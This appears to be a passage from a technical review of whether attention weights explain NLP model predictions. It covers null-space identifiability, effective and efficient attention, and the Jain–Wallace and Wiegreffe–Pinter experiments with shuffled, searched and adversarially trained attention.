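| Product reviews (Amazon) | 88.7 | 92.4 | 90.7 | 92.5 |

Compared with the standard design, shortening the keys from 64 components to 1 raised accuracy on all ten datasets, by between 1.6 and 8.1 percentage points, and so did lengthening the value vectors alone. The clearest loss was on SST, where lengthening the value vectors when the keys had only 1 component lowered accuracy from 64.3 to 59.9 percent.

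These gains are probably better evidence about the tasks than about identifiability. With keys of length 1, a head can only rank tokens along a single scale or its reverse, which may be enough for sentiment classification. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that harder tasks need longer keys.

Later experiments on harder tasks support them. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports that transformers of several sizes could not infer a numerical function from examples in their input unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the input dimension. In October 2026, Tokui and colleagues compared language models with 0.6 billion parameters on retrieving information from texts of up to 262,144 tokens. Models with keys of length 128 and value vectors of length 512, the combination that favours identifiable weights, averaged 31.3 out of 100,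 while models with the two lengths swapped averaged 37.8. Each configuration was trained only three times, and scores varied by several points between runs, but the longer value vectors did not improve on a model that used 128 for both.

Lengthening the value vectors also has a limit as a remedy. A head computes them from token vectors, so their rank cannot exceed the length of those vectors, which was 512 in the classifiers. In the trained film-review model, the dimension of the null space stayed at zero only up to about 380 tokens. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the shortfall to similarities between words that occur together. For a text of 262,144 tokens, this remedy would require token vectors of nearly that length or longer.

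### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues had proposed a different remedy in 2019, which changes the heatmap rather than the model. They split the weights into a part in the null space, which has no effect on the head's output, and a part at right angles to that space. They call the second part effective attention.

Sun and Marasović spelled out the computation in 2021. A singular value decomposition of the value matrix $V$ yields perpendicular vectors $u_1, \dots, u_k$ of length one that span the null space, one for each direction that $V$ maps to zero. The investigator takes the dot product of the weights $\alpha$ with each of these vectors, which measures how much of the weights lies in that direction, and subtracts that amount:

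$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \alpha - \sum_{m=1}^{k} (\alpha \cdot u_m)\, u_m.$$

If the polarity scores 4, 2 and 0 in the three-word review are treated as one-component value vectors, the weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) give an output of 2.8. Subtracting the null-space part of these weights leaves the effective attention, (0.56, 0.28, 0). The alternative weights (0.4, 0.6, 0) give the same output and the same effective attention. Any two sets of weights with the same output have the same effective attention, because they differ only within the null space. Effective attention is therefore identifiable from the head's output, given the value vectors.

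Effective attention is identifiable because it retains only the information about the weights that the output already contains. The effective weight of "film" is zero because its value is zero, and it would still be zero if the model gave "film" 99 percent of the weight. Effective attention is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that would produce the output, including sets with negative weights or totals other than one. Choosing this set is a convention, since the weights (0.7, 0, 0.3) also give 2.8 and nothing in the model's computation makes them less relevant to the output.

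### What changed in BERT

Brunner and colleagues compared the original and effective weights on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. For passages of fewer than 64 tokens, the correlation between the two was 1, because there was no null space to remove. Beyond 64 tokens, the correlation fell as the passages got longer.

They also averaged the weights by type of token. Clark and colleagues had found that BERT's middle layers attend heavily to the separator, while its deepest layers attend to full stops and commas. The mid-layer peak on the separator disappeared in the effective weights, as did a sharp peak on punctuation between layers 10 and 12. Clark and colleagues had already suspected from an analysis of gradients that attention to the separator generally does nothing.

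Effective attention may give the separator little weight in a long text because the separator's value vector is short. The value vectors of the other tokens can usually combine to match a short vector using only small weights, so the projection moves nearly all of the separator's weight into the null space. Effective attention treats the same behaviour differently in a short text. With 60 tokens, the separator would usually keep its full weight, even if its value vector were just as short.

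In one head in layer 4, Brunner and colleagues found that the effective weights highlighted a link between the verb "make" and the pronoun "them", 48 positions away. The separator and the classification token, a marker at the start of every BERT input, had dominated the original heatmap. Brunner and colleagues warned against generalizing from one example.

Sun and Marasović followed this up with BERT-base models trained on five language-understanding tasks. They sorted 1,000 heatmaps per task by visual pattern, using a classifier that Kovaleva and colleagues had trained on 400 hand-labelled heatmaps. Vertical stripes, which appear when many positions attend to the same token (usually a separator or classification token), became less common on all five tasks. On MRPC, a set of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases, their share fell from 31.8 to 13.0 percent. The share of blocks, which appear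 when tokens attend within their own sentence, rose from 3.4 to 25.5 percent.

In the final layer, the separator stopped dominating on all but one task, and nouns, verbs and pronouns received more weight. The classification token kept its weight, unlike in the single example from 2019. Sun and Marasović recommended effective attention for studying transformers because it is more closely tied to the output.

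Some of these shifts may come from the method. The classifier had learned from ordinary heatmaps, which contain no negative weights. The sentence pairs in the MRPC development set also average only 58 tokens, according to Brunner and colleagues, so effective and original weights should be identical for many of them. Yet well over half of the heatmaps with vertical stripes, alone or combined with a diagonal, moved to another category. Padding, the empty tokens that bring short texts up to a fixed length, may explain this. If the computation included these tokens, even a short text would have a null space.

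### A version that sums to one

In 2024, Naim and Asher objected that effective attention is hard to interpret because its weights can be negative and need not sum to one. They argue that people can understand a head's output as a mixture of tokens only if the weights form a probability distribution. For example, the effective weights (0.56, 0.28, 0) sum to 0.84. If the polarity score of "film" were −2 instead of 0, the same original weights would give effective weights of (0.4, 0.2, −0.2).

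Brunner and colleagues anticipated this. They considered requiring the weights to sum to one but decided against it, because their null space already separates the part of the weights that affects the output from the part that does not. They also thought the signs of the effective weights might be informative.

Naim and Asher's alternative is efficient attention, which appends a column of ones to $V$ before computing the null space. The projection then removes only changes that preserve both the output and the total weight. For the review, the projection turns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) into (0.53, 0.33, 0.13), which still sums to one and gives an output of 2.8.

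Adding the same constant to every value does not change their version, an advantage they do not mention. Suppose a learned constant adds 2 to every value, making the values 6, 4 and 2. Because the weights sum to one, this raises the output by 2 whatever the weights are, so the possible alternative weights stay the same. Efficient attention also stays the same, but effective attention changes from (0.56, 0.28, 0) to (0.51, 0.34, 0.17), so "film" gains weight even though the review has not changed. Naim and Asher assume in their derivation that there is no such constant.

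Efficient weights can be negative, although Brunner and colleagues claim to prove that they never are. If the original weights are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the values are again 4, 2 and 0, efficient attention is (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). Their argument works for two tokens. To extend it, they write the last weight as one minus the others and apply the result for fewer tokens, but the remaining weights no longer meet the conditions of that result. An investigator who wants a true probability distribution could search for the non-negative weights with the smallest sum of squares that give the same output and sum to one, an option Brunner and colleagues mention. In the example, this gives (0.97, 0.03, 0), close to the original.

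Naim and Asher tested efficient attention on four text-classification datasets, using Wiegreffe and Pinter's single-layer architecture. They did not test transformers. When they first replaced the original weights with the efficient ones, predictions changed by 0.02 to 0.03 (root mean square), which they attributed to approximation errors. An exact projection cannot change the output, so this experiment mainly checks the computation's numerical accuracy.

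Naim and Asher's second experiment used an adversary, a model trained to match another model's predictions while attending differently. They report that the two models' efficient weights were nearly the same, but one of their own measures contradicts this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between the efficient weights was 0.33 for IMDB reviews and 0.70 for a set of newsgroup posts. Two equally long weight vectors with no token in common would have a distance of 0.71. The adversary matched the predictions well on IMDB but poorly on the newsgroup posts. Differences in the efficient weights are expected, because many head outputs can lead to the same prediction, and weights that produce different outputs have different efficient versions.

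The third experiment was meant to show that different efficient weights lead to different predictions. Naim and Asher replaced each weight $\alpha_t$ with $1 - \alpha_t$ and projected the result, and the predictions changed. But the new weights sum to $T - 1$ instead of one. For a text of 100 tokens, the classifier receives 99 times the normal total weight, which alone might have changed the predictions.

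Published tests of both methods seem to cover only BERT and smaller models. Work on newer language models has measured the value vectors instead. In *ReasonCACHE* (2026), fewer than half of the available dimensions accounted for 90 percent of the variance in most heads' value vectors in the model's final layer. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) found that value matrices largely discard the components of a token's vector that have unusually large activations. The weights could therefore change with little effect on the output in many directions beyond those in the exact null space. Effective attention removes these extra directions only if the investigator sets a threshold for what counts as zero, and the heatmap then depends on that threshold.

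## Searching for different weights on a single input

Null-space algebra identifies the changes to the attention weights that preserve a head's output. Jain and Wallace tested whether other weights would preserve a trained model's prediction, which matters more to someone reading a heatmap. For each text, they ran the model normally, then replaced the attention weights and recomputed the prediction, keeping the hidden states and output layer fixed. In one test, they shuffled the original weights at random. In the other, they used an optimizer to search for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged.

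### Tasks and models

The experiments covered text classification, question answering and inference between sentences, all in English.

| Dataset | Task | Average tokens | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of film-review sentences | 19 | 0.81 |
| IMDB | Sentiment of full film reviews | 179 | 0.88 |
| ADR Tweets | Whether a tweet mentions an adverse drug reaction | 20 | 0.61 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Baseball or hockey | 115 | 0.94 |
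| AG News | World or business news | 36 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | Whether a hospital discharge summary carries the code for diabetes | 1,858 | 0.79 |
| Anemia | Acute or chronic anaemia, from discharge summaries | 2,188 | 0.92 |
| CNN | Filling in a missing name from a news article | 761 | 0.64 |
| bAbI 1, 2 and 3 | Questions that require one, two or three supporting facts | 8, 67 and 421 | 1.00, 0.48 and 0.62 |
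| SNLI | Whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another | 14 | 0.78 |

The scores are F1 (a combination of precision and recall) for classification, accuracy for question answering and micro-F1 for SNLI. They are for the bidirectional LSTM classifier with one attention layer. Its word vectors had length 300 and its hidden size was 128, except on bAbI, where these were 50 and 30. On SNLI, the model attends to the words of the first sentence, and the query encodes the second. Jain and Wallace also trained convolutional models and models that encode each word separately, but their main conclusions are about the LSTM.

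### Shuffling the weights

For each text, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the original attention weights among the tokens 100 times, measured the total variation distance (TVD) between each new prediction and the original one, and took the median.

In the three-word review "brilliant funny film", the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and the polarity scores are 4, 2 and 0. A shuffle is equally likely to give the 0.6 weight to any of the three words. The review's score is 2.8 if "brilliant" gets that weight, 2.0 if "funny" does and 1.2 if "film" does. These scores correspond to probabilities of 0.94, 0.88 and 0.77, so the median TVD over many shuffles would be about 0.06.

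The average of the three scores is 2.0, the same score that equal weights would give. The two match for any text, because over many shuffles each token receives every weight equally often. A small median change therefore suggests that the model would have made much the same prediction if it had averaged its hidden states equally.

Jain and Wallace found many texts in which one token had a large weight, but shuffling the weights still made little difference to the prediction. For the negative film review containing "what a waste of time", the median change was 0.006.

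That figure is small partly because the prediction was so confident. The model converts a score to a probability, and an output of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6. Raising that output by 0.006 takes an increase of 0.48 in the score, which would raise an output of 0.50 to 0.62. Jain and Wallace sorted their results by the largest attention weight and by predicted class, but not by confidence, so their plots do not separate texts whose scores barely changed from texts where a larger change in score produced only a small change in probability.

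In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) attributed the weak effect of shuffling attention weights to the similarity of the hidden states. If the hidden states are similar, any weighted average of them is similar too. They measured this similarity with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state in a text and their mean, which equals 1 if all the hidden states point in the same direction. Across 12 datasets, the average conicity of LSTM hidden states ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. On IMDB it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions.

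They also trained LSTMs whose hidden states differed more, and reported that shuffling did affect these models' predictions. This supports their account, but a conicity of 0.43 corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees between a typical hidden state and the mean, so different weights could still produce considerably different averages.

### Where shuffling does change the prediction

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues repeated the shuffling test and also measured how much accuracy the models lost. The table gives accuracy in percent for recurrent models with additive attention.

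| Dataset | Input | Original weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | One text | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| IMDB | One text | 90.7 | 85.6 |
| AG News | One text | 96.4 | 95.5 |
| Yelp reviews | One text | 66.7 | 58.9 |
| SNLI | Two sentences | 75.7 | 34.7 |
| MultiNLI | Two sentences | 61.1 | 33.5 |
| CNN | Article and question | 63.4 | 8.6 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | Story and question | 96.1 | 28.3 |

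When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights, the models did about as well on SNLI and MultiNLI as guessing among the three possible labels. In these models, the second sentence or the question is used only as the query, which affects only the attention weights, and the output layer receives only the weighted average of the first text's hidden states. Shuffling the weights therefore removes nearly all the information about the second text that could reach the output layer. A single-text classifier doesn't lose information this way because it has no second text.

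Translation models were just as sensitive. On one English-German dataset, shuffling reduced the model's translation quality score from 31.3 points to 1.6.

Jain and Wallace describe large changes in the prediction as the exception. Vashishth and colleagues' results suggest that this holds for classifying single texts, but not for tasks that pair a text with a question or a second sentence. Wiegreffe and Pinter cite Jain and Wallace's plot for CNN question answering as a case where shuffled weights do not easily give the same prediction.

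### Searching for the most different weights

Shuffling only rearranges the numbers the model computed. The second test allows any non-negative weights that sum to one. Jain and Wallace call the weights it finds adversarial attention, and they search for $k$ sets of them at once. If $\alpha$ denotes the original weights and $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}$ the alternatives, the search maximizes

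$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)})$$

on the condition that, for every $i$,

$$\mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(x, \alpha^{(i)}), \hat{y}(x, \alpha)\big) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\hat{y}(x, \alpha)$ is the prediction for text $x$ with weights $\alpha$. The first sum grows with the alternatives' distance from the original weights, and the second grows with the differences among the alternatives. The second counts for much less because it is half the average JSD between pairs of alternatives, so it cannot exceed 0.35, while the first can reach $0.69k$.

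The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering. Jain and Wallace chose the larger value because question answering has many possible answers, and small changes in many probabilities can add up to a sizeable TVD.

A gradient-based optimizer cannot easily enforce a strict limit, so they replaced the condition with a penalty:

$$f - \frac{\lambda}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\big(0,\; \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}(x, \alpha^{(i)}), \hat{y}(x, \alpha)) - \epsilon\big), \qquad \lambda = 500.$$

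Their paper prints a plus sign before the penalty, but they presumably meant a minus sign. The search maximizes this expression, so a plus sign would favor alternatives that exceed the tolerance. With $\lambda = 500$, an alternative that exceeds the tolerance by 0.01 incurs a penalty of $5/k$.

The full procedure for one text has four steps:

1. Compute the hidden states, the original weights and the original prediction.
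2. Run the optimizer to obtain $k$ alternative sets of weights.
3. Pass each set through the output layer with the same hidden states, and record its TVD and JSD from the original.
4. Discard any set whose TVD exceeds $\epsilon$, and report the largest JSD among the rest.

The last step is necessary because a penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out. If no alternative passes, the result is zero. A high result proves that very different weights exist for that text, but a low result is weaker evidence that they don't, because the optimizer may have missed them.

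### Why the search favours extreme heatmaps

The JSD from the original weights is a convex function of the alternative weights, so its maximum over a region with flat sides lies at a corner. In a two-class classifier with a single attention layer, the tolerance confines the text's score to an interval. The weights that keep the score in this interval form a region with flat sides, and each corner has at most two nonzero weights, however long the text is. For "brilliant funny film" with a tolerance of 0.01, the corner with the largest JSD is (0.31, 0.69, 0).

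The search therefore pushes towards heatmaps that put nearly all the weight on one or two tokens. Wiegreffe and Pinter give the example of an IMDB review containing the words "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". The classifier rates the review positive with a probability above 0.998, both with the original weights and after the per-input search moved all the weight to a single token.

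One suitable token is enough for such a result. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.01 and its hidden state alone would give a prediction within the tolerance. Moving all the weight to that token yields a JSD of about 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69.

The hostile film review may well contain a suitable token. Its score is about −4.6, and a tolerance of 0.01 permits any score below about −3.9. The score is a weighted average of the tokens' polarity scores, so at least one token must have a polarity score of −4.6 or lower. If a token with little original weight also has a polarity score below −3.9, it can be given all the weight. In a bidirectional LSTM, even a word such as "was" can have a strongly negative polarity score, because its hidden state also reflects the words around it.

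### What the search found

Jain and Wallace plotted the largest JSD for each text in histograms, one for each dataset and encoder. For the LSTM, many texts had values near 0.69, so the search found almost entirely different weights that kept the prediction within the tolerance.

Besides the hostile review, where weights favouring "was" kept the output at 0.01, Jain and Wallace print examples from eight datasets. They report changes in prediction from 0.001 to 0.006 for these examples, including 0.005 for an SST sentence that calls a film "meandering inarticulate and ultimately disappointing".

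Jain and Wallace found only a weak tendency for texts with concentrated attention to allow fewer alternative weights. Every dataset contained many texts in which one token had a large weight but very different alternatives existed. This fits the geometry of the previous examples, in which a large weight fixes the heatmap only if no mixture of other tokens can replace the favoured token.

The question-answering examples are less dramatic than they first appear. In one bAbI story, John and Sandra both travel to the garden, and the question asks where Sandra is. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that the alternative weights in such examples favour another occurrence of the correct answer, in this case the other "garden". The prediction changed by 0.003, which they do not find surprising because an LSTM's hidden state usually still reflects the word at its own position. The JSD treats the two occurrences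 as different tokens, although both heatmaps highlight the word that answers the question. The difference still matters to someone who wants to know which sentence the model used, since only one of the two is about Sandra.

This example also shows how the two tests can disagree. Random shuffles usually damage the prediction because they move the weight to words that are not the answer, but a search can look for the few positions that preserve the prediction.

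### The exception for diabetes

For discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, however, shuffling the weights changed the predictions substantially. The search found only alternatives with a low JSD from the original weights, although it found alternatives with a high JSD for patients without diabetes. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few tokens indicate diabetes with high precision, and that the predicted probability of diabetes drops when the model does not attend to them enough.

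An example shows why a longer summary does not help in finding very different weights. Suppose one word has a polarity score of 6 and every other word has a score of −2. If the decisive word has a weight of 0.75, the summary's score is 4 and the probability of diabetes is 0.98. To keep the probability within 0.01, this word's weight must stay between 0.69 and 0.85. The remaining weight can be distributed freely among the other words, but the JSD cannot exceed about 0.19, even with 1,858 tokens. If the decisive word is absent, all the polarity scores are −2, so every set of weights gives the same prediction.

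The similarity of the hidden states does not predict this exception. Mohankumar and colleagues measured a higher average conicity for Diabetes (0.61) than for Anemia (0.46). But their figure averages over whole documents, so one or two unusual hidden states among nearly 2,000 would hardly affect it. About four fifths of the summaries in Jain and Wallace's test set also have no diabetes code.

### Would a model produce these weights?

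Wiegreffe and Pinter object that attention weights cannot be treated separately from the rest of the model. The scoring function that computes them was trained together with the encoder and the output layer, so each part depends on the others. In their view, Jain and Wallace removed the link that made attention seem explanatory, which is that the model had learned which tokens to attend to.

The search also starts over for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 weights to adjust, and in a two-class task only one number has to stay the same, so Wiegreffe and Pinter find it unsurprising that alternative weights exist. Nobody had shown that one model could produce such weights across a dataset. In the slides for their talk, Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the method as "post-hoc tweaking" in which no model is trained.

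*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) makes the same point about how many weights are possible, and adds that nobody would rely on these weights as explanations because the model never produces them. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) also criticizes the setting, calling it artificial.

Jain and Wallace had conceded part of this, acknowledging that the alternative weights might be unlikely under the attention module itself. They did not measure how unlikely, and there is no direct way to measure this from the module, because it computes one set of weights for a text and assigns no probability to any other.

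Taken literally, the objection would exclude every alternative, because a model with fixed parameters produces exactly one set of weights for each text. Requiring that the model could produce the weights is informative only if its parameters may change. Even then, the requirement excludes some weights that the search allows. The scoring function computes weights from the same hidden states that the model averages, so two tokens with nearly identical hidden states get nearly equal weights unless the function is extremely sensitive to small differences. The search can give one of them 0.9 and the other almost nothing.

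### What survives the objection

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the measurements despite their objection. They replicated the search on SST and Diabetes, and they agree that binary classifiers can reach the same prediction through many different weightings. So for many texts, the prediction and the rest of the model do not determine the attention weights. This depends on the output layer and the hidden states, and it holds even if no scoring function could produce the alternative weights.

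A large weight on "waste" in a heatmap does not show that the output would have been different if the model had attended elsewhere, though people often infer this. Jain and Wallace made the model attend elsewhere, and the output was the same. Their test does not show that the word was unimportant, because the word remained in the text and still influenced the other hidden states.

The results do not show that the two heatmaps explain equally well how the model reached its prediction. The model computed and used one set of weights, while an optimizer found the other. Jain and Wallace write that one may view the alternatives as "equally plausible explanations", but Wiegreffe and Pinter reject this inference. Jain and Wallace do allow that attention might provide a sufficient explanation without covering every possible one.

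The results are also limited in scope. Jain and Wallace note that they tested only a handful of attention mechanisms, focused on recurrent encoders and left out tasks such as translation. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that some of the datasets hardly require attention. When they forced the classifier to weight all hidden states equally, its F1 score on AG News fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Learned weights that contribute so little to performance are a poor test of whether attention can explain predictions. In AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter advise researchers to draw separate conclusions for each task.

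Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much attention weights vary without any search, by training the same classifier from eight random starting points and comparing the resulting weights with those of their original model. On SST the weights were surprisingly stable, so the alternatives that the search found there differ from the original weights by much more than a new starting point would produce.

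For Diabetes summaries without the diagnosis, the weights varied widely from one training run to the next. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that this makes the search's high JSDs less impressive. The variation also weakens their own objection for these texts, because ordinary training produced very different heatmaps. However, the models also learned different hidden states, so their weights are not alternatives for a single fixed model.

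## Training a second model that predicts alike but attends differently

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to searching for alternative weights separately for each input, so they trained a single model to produce them for a whole dataset. This trained adversary is a second classifier that learns to reproduce the predictions of an ordinarily trained classifier while attending to different tokens.

### How the adversary learns

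Training adjusts the adversary's parameters to lower this loss, summed over the texts in each batch:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(i)} = \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}_a^{(i)}, \hat{y}_b^{(i)}\big) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\alpha_a^{(i)} \,\|\, \alpha_b^{(i)}\big).$$

The index $i$ marks the text, $a$ the adversary and $b$ the original model, whose parameters stay fixed. The first term falls as the two predictions get closer, and the second lowers the loss as the adversary's attention weights move away from the original ones. The loss does not include the correct labels, so the adversary learns to copy the original model's mistakes too.

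The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much the prediction can change in exchange for a given change in the attention weights. Suppose the adversary starts with the original weights and then moves all its attention to a token whose original weight was 0.01. The KL divergence rises from 0 to ln 100, about 4.6. With $\lambda = 0.001$, this move lowers the loss only if it raises the TVD by less than 0.0046. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the limit is 0.046.

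Wiegreffe and Pinter train with the KL divergence but report the JSD, and the two behave differently when the attention weights are very far apart. If the token's original weight had been 0.0001, the KL divergence would have doubled to 9.2, while the JSD would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.69. With a large $\lambda$, training can therefore keep making the predictions agree less in exchange for changes in the weights that barely raise the JSD.

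Unlike the per-input search, this loss sets no limit on how much the prediction for any one text can change. An average TVD of 0.014 could mean that every prediction moved by 0.014, or that 1.4 percent of them reversed completely and the rest stayed the same. The adversary also has its own encoder, so its value vectors differ from the original model's.

### How far the weights moved

Wiegreffe and Pinter tried at least ten values of $\lambda$ on each of four datasets. For each dataset, the table shows the adversary with the highest F1 score among those whose average JSD from the original weights was at least 0.4. The last two columns are for a model trained with $\lambda = 0$, which only copies predictions.

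| Dataset | F1, original | F1, adversary | TVD | JSD | TVD, $\lambda = 0$ | JSD, $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.41 | 0.012 | 0.10 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.48 | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.51 | 0.032 | 0.08 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.41 | 0.011 | 0.04 |

The adversaries' F1 scores are on par with the originals'. Most of the TVD comes from imperfect copying, since the models with $\lambda = 0$ already differ from the original in their predictions. Attending differently increased the TVD by only 0.003 to 0.009 compared with those models.

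The JSD values are less stable than they appear in the table. On SST, raising $\lambda$ from 0.00052 to 0.000525 lifted the average JSD from 0.15 to 0.51. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) repeated the experiment with $\lambda = 0.000525$ and got 0.32. They also trained adversaries on three datasets that Wiegreffe and Pinter had left out at this stage. The AG News adversary reached a JSD of 0.66 with a TVD of only 0.009, while the adversary for tweets about adverse drug reactions reached a JSD of 0.19.

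### Reading the TVD-JSD curve

Each adversary is a point on a plot with average JSD on the horizontal axis and average TVD on the vertical axis. Varying $\lambda$ traces a curve. A convex curve stays low at first and rises late, so the weights can change a lot before the predictions change much. Wiegreffe and Pinter read this shape as support for the claim that attention is not explanation. A concave curve rises early and would count against the claim, because even a modest change in the weights would considerably change the predictions.

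Most of their curves are convex. On IMDB, increasing the JSD from 0.04 to 0.41 raised the TVD by 0.003. The next increase, to 0.62, raised it by 0.008, and the last, to 0.69, by 0.016. Part of this steepening comes from the JSD itself, which cannot exceed 0.69 however large the KL divergence grows.

On SST the curve is almost flat. Adversaries with very different values of $\lambda$ reached a JSD of about 0.62 with a TVD of 0.036 to 0.039, only slightly above the TVD of 0.032 for the model that only copied predictions.

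For patients with diabetes, the curve is nearly concave. Jain and Wallace had found the same exception with their search. It is less visible in averages over the whole dataset because only a fifth of the test summaries have the diabetes code. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the F1 score on Diabetes fell from 0.775 to 0.690, although the average TVD was only 0.051. If the entire change affected patients with diabetes, their average TVD would be 0.26.

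The results of the per-input search lie well below the curves because the search found weights that differed more from the originals while changing the predictions less. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore say that the search considerably exaggerates how easily attention can change. In the IMDB review where the search had moved all the weight to one token, the trained adversary kept the weights of several tokens above 0.1.

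### Objections to the adversary

*Staying True to Your Word* argues that copying the original model's mistakes severely limits the search, because a model that makes the same mistakes will tend to use the same patterns in the data and therefore attend to similar tokens. This would make a failure to find an adversary less informative, but it does not weaken the successes, which occurred despite the restriction. The paper also objects that a high JSD cannot distinguish a reasonable alternative explanation from a misleading one, since two heatmaps can highlight different relevant words.

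In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), Madsen, Meade and colleagues object that the adversary has a different training objective, so the experiment no longer tests the standard model. They accept the experiment as a criticism of the per-input search but not as a measure of faithfulness. Their objection is fair as a limit on what the adversary can show about the original model's weights. The adversary still shows that, on these datasets, the same architecture can attend differently and predict much the same.

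The F1 scores at JSDs of 0.41 to 0.51 contradict Madsen and colleagues' further claim that the experiment shows attention cannot change significantly without affecting performance. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that they have confirmed Jain and Wallace's hypothesis for LSTM classifiers on some tasks, and that anyone looking to attention for the one true explanation of a prediction should therefore be cautious.

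How easily an adversary succeeds depends on the encoder. *Staying True to Your Word* repeated the test with LSTMs that also had to predict masked words, an objective meant to keep each hidden state closer to its own word. With these encoders, adversaries generally had to change the predictions more to reach the same JSD.

### Equal weights as a control

Wiegreffe and Pinter added three controls to help interpret results like these. In one, they tested whether a dataset requires attention at all by training the same classifier with its attention weights frozen to be equal. The classifier could still learn everything except where to attend.

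F1 barely fell on the two news datasets, from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and by even less on AG News. It fell by 0.009 on SST, 0.023 on IMDB and 0.039 on Anemia. The largest drop was on Diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and excluded the news datasets from their later tests, but kept SST as a borderline case.

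Training with equal attention weights tests whether the task requires learned weights, which can differ from whether a trained model uses them. A classifier trained with equal weights can adapt its encoder to them, but one trained with ordinary attention may depend on the weights it learned. *Staying True to Your Word* put equal weights into an already trained IMDB classifier, and F1 fell by 10 percentage points, whereas it fell by 2.3 points when Wiegreffe and Pinter trained with equal weights. On Diabetes, the same replacement reduced F1 to zero. A small loss from training with equal weights therefore does not show that an ordinary model does not depend on its attention weights.

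The classifier with equal attention weights is also a second model that attends differently. On SST, its point lies below the adversary's curve, which means its predictions were closer to the original model's than those of adversarially trained models whose attention differed by the same amount.

### Variation between training runs

The second control measures how much the attention weights vary without an adversary by training the classifier from eight random seeds, numbers that determine its starting point. The weights vary little on SST but widely on Diabetes summaries without the diagnosis.

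The adversary's JSD of 0.51 on SST is therefore far more than chance would produce. On Diabetes, ordinary training variation might account for some of the 0.41, although the model that only copied predictions reached just 0.10.

More recent studies have repeated this control with transformers on a much larger scale. They use layer-wise relevance propagation to explain predictions. This method traces the output back through the layers and gives each token a relevance score, so the results concern these scores rather than raw attention weights. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) trained a French language model with different random seeds to separate opinion pieces from news reports. The models were similarly accurate, but their explanations varied. Bogaert and colleagues argue that researchers should describe how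 explanations vary across equally accurate models, rather than explain only one.

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 models per task. They compared the models whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable, using only texts on which all of these models made the same prediction. They measured stability by correlating each model's explanation with the average of the others.

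In one experiment, models classified ten-word sentences that differed only in whether they contained "John" or "James". The explanations were almost identical across models and highlighted the name. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The models still classified every sentence correctly, but the average correlation between their explanations for this class fell to about 0.7. No word in these sentences was evidence for the label, so there was no particular word for the explanations to highlight.

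The same reasoning may explain the Diabetes result. A summary belongs to the negative class because it lacks signs of diabetes, so no particular token needs a large weight.

Loncour and colleagues found that the stability of explanations depended more on the task than on the class. Explanations were more stable when models separated astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than when they separated news from opinion. They suggest this is because the two kinds of abstract differ more clearly in vocabulary than news and opinion do, although the two tasks also differ in text length and language. A baseline for random variation measured on one dataset may therefore not apply to another.

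### Guiding a network that cannot see context

Wiegreffe and Pinter's third control tests whether attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They replaced the LSTM with a small network that processes each token separately, so the value vector for "film" is the same in every review. They then imposed a fixed set of attention weights on each text, during both training and testing, and measured how well the network classified the texts. They argued that if the adversary's weights are a genuine alternative, this network should perform as well with them as with the original weights.

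The table gives the F1 scores for four sources of weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the original LSTM's weights worked better than those the network learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the weights are not arbitrary and that they reflect how important each token is in a way that does not depend on one model.

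The adversary's weights did much worse on three datasets. On SST and IMDB they did worse than equal weights. A classifier that called every text positive would score about 0.67 on either dataset, so the network learned little from the texts when it had to use the adversary's weights.

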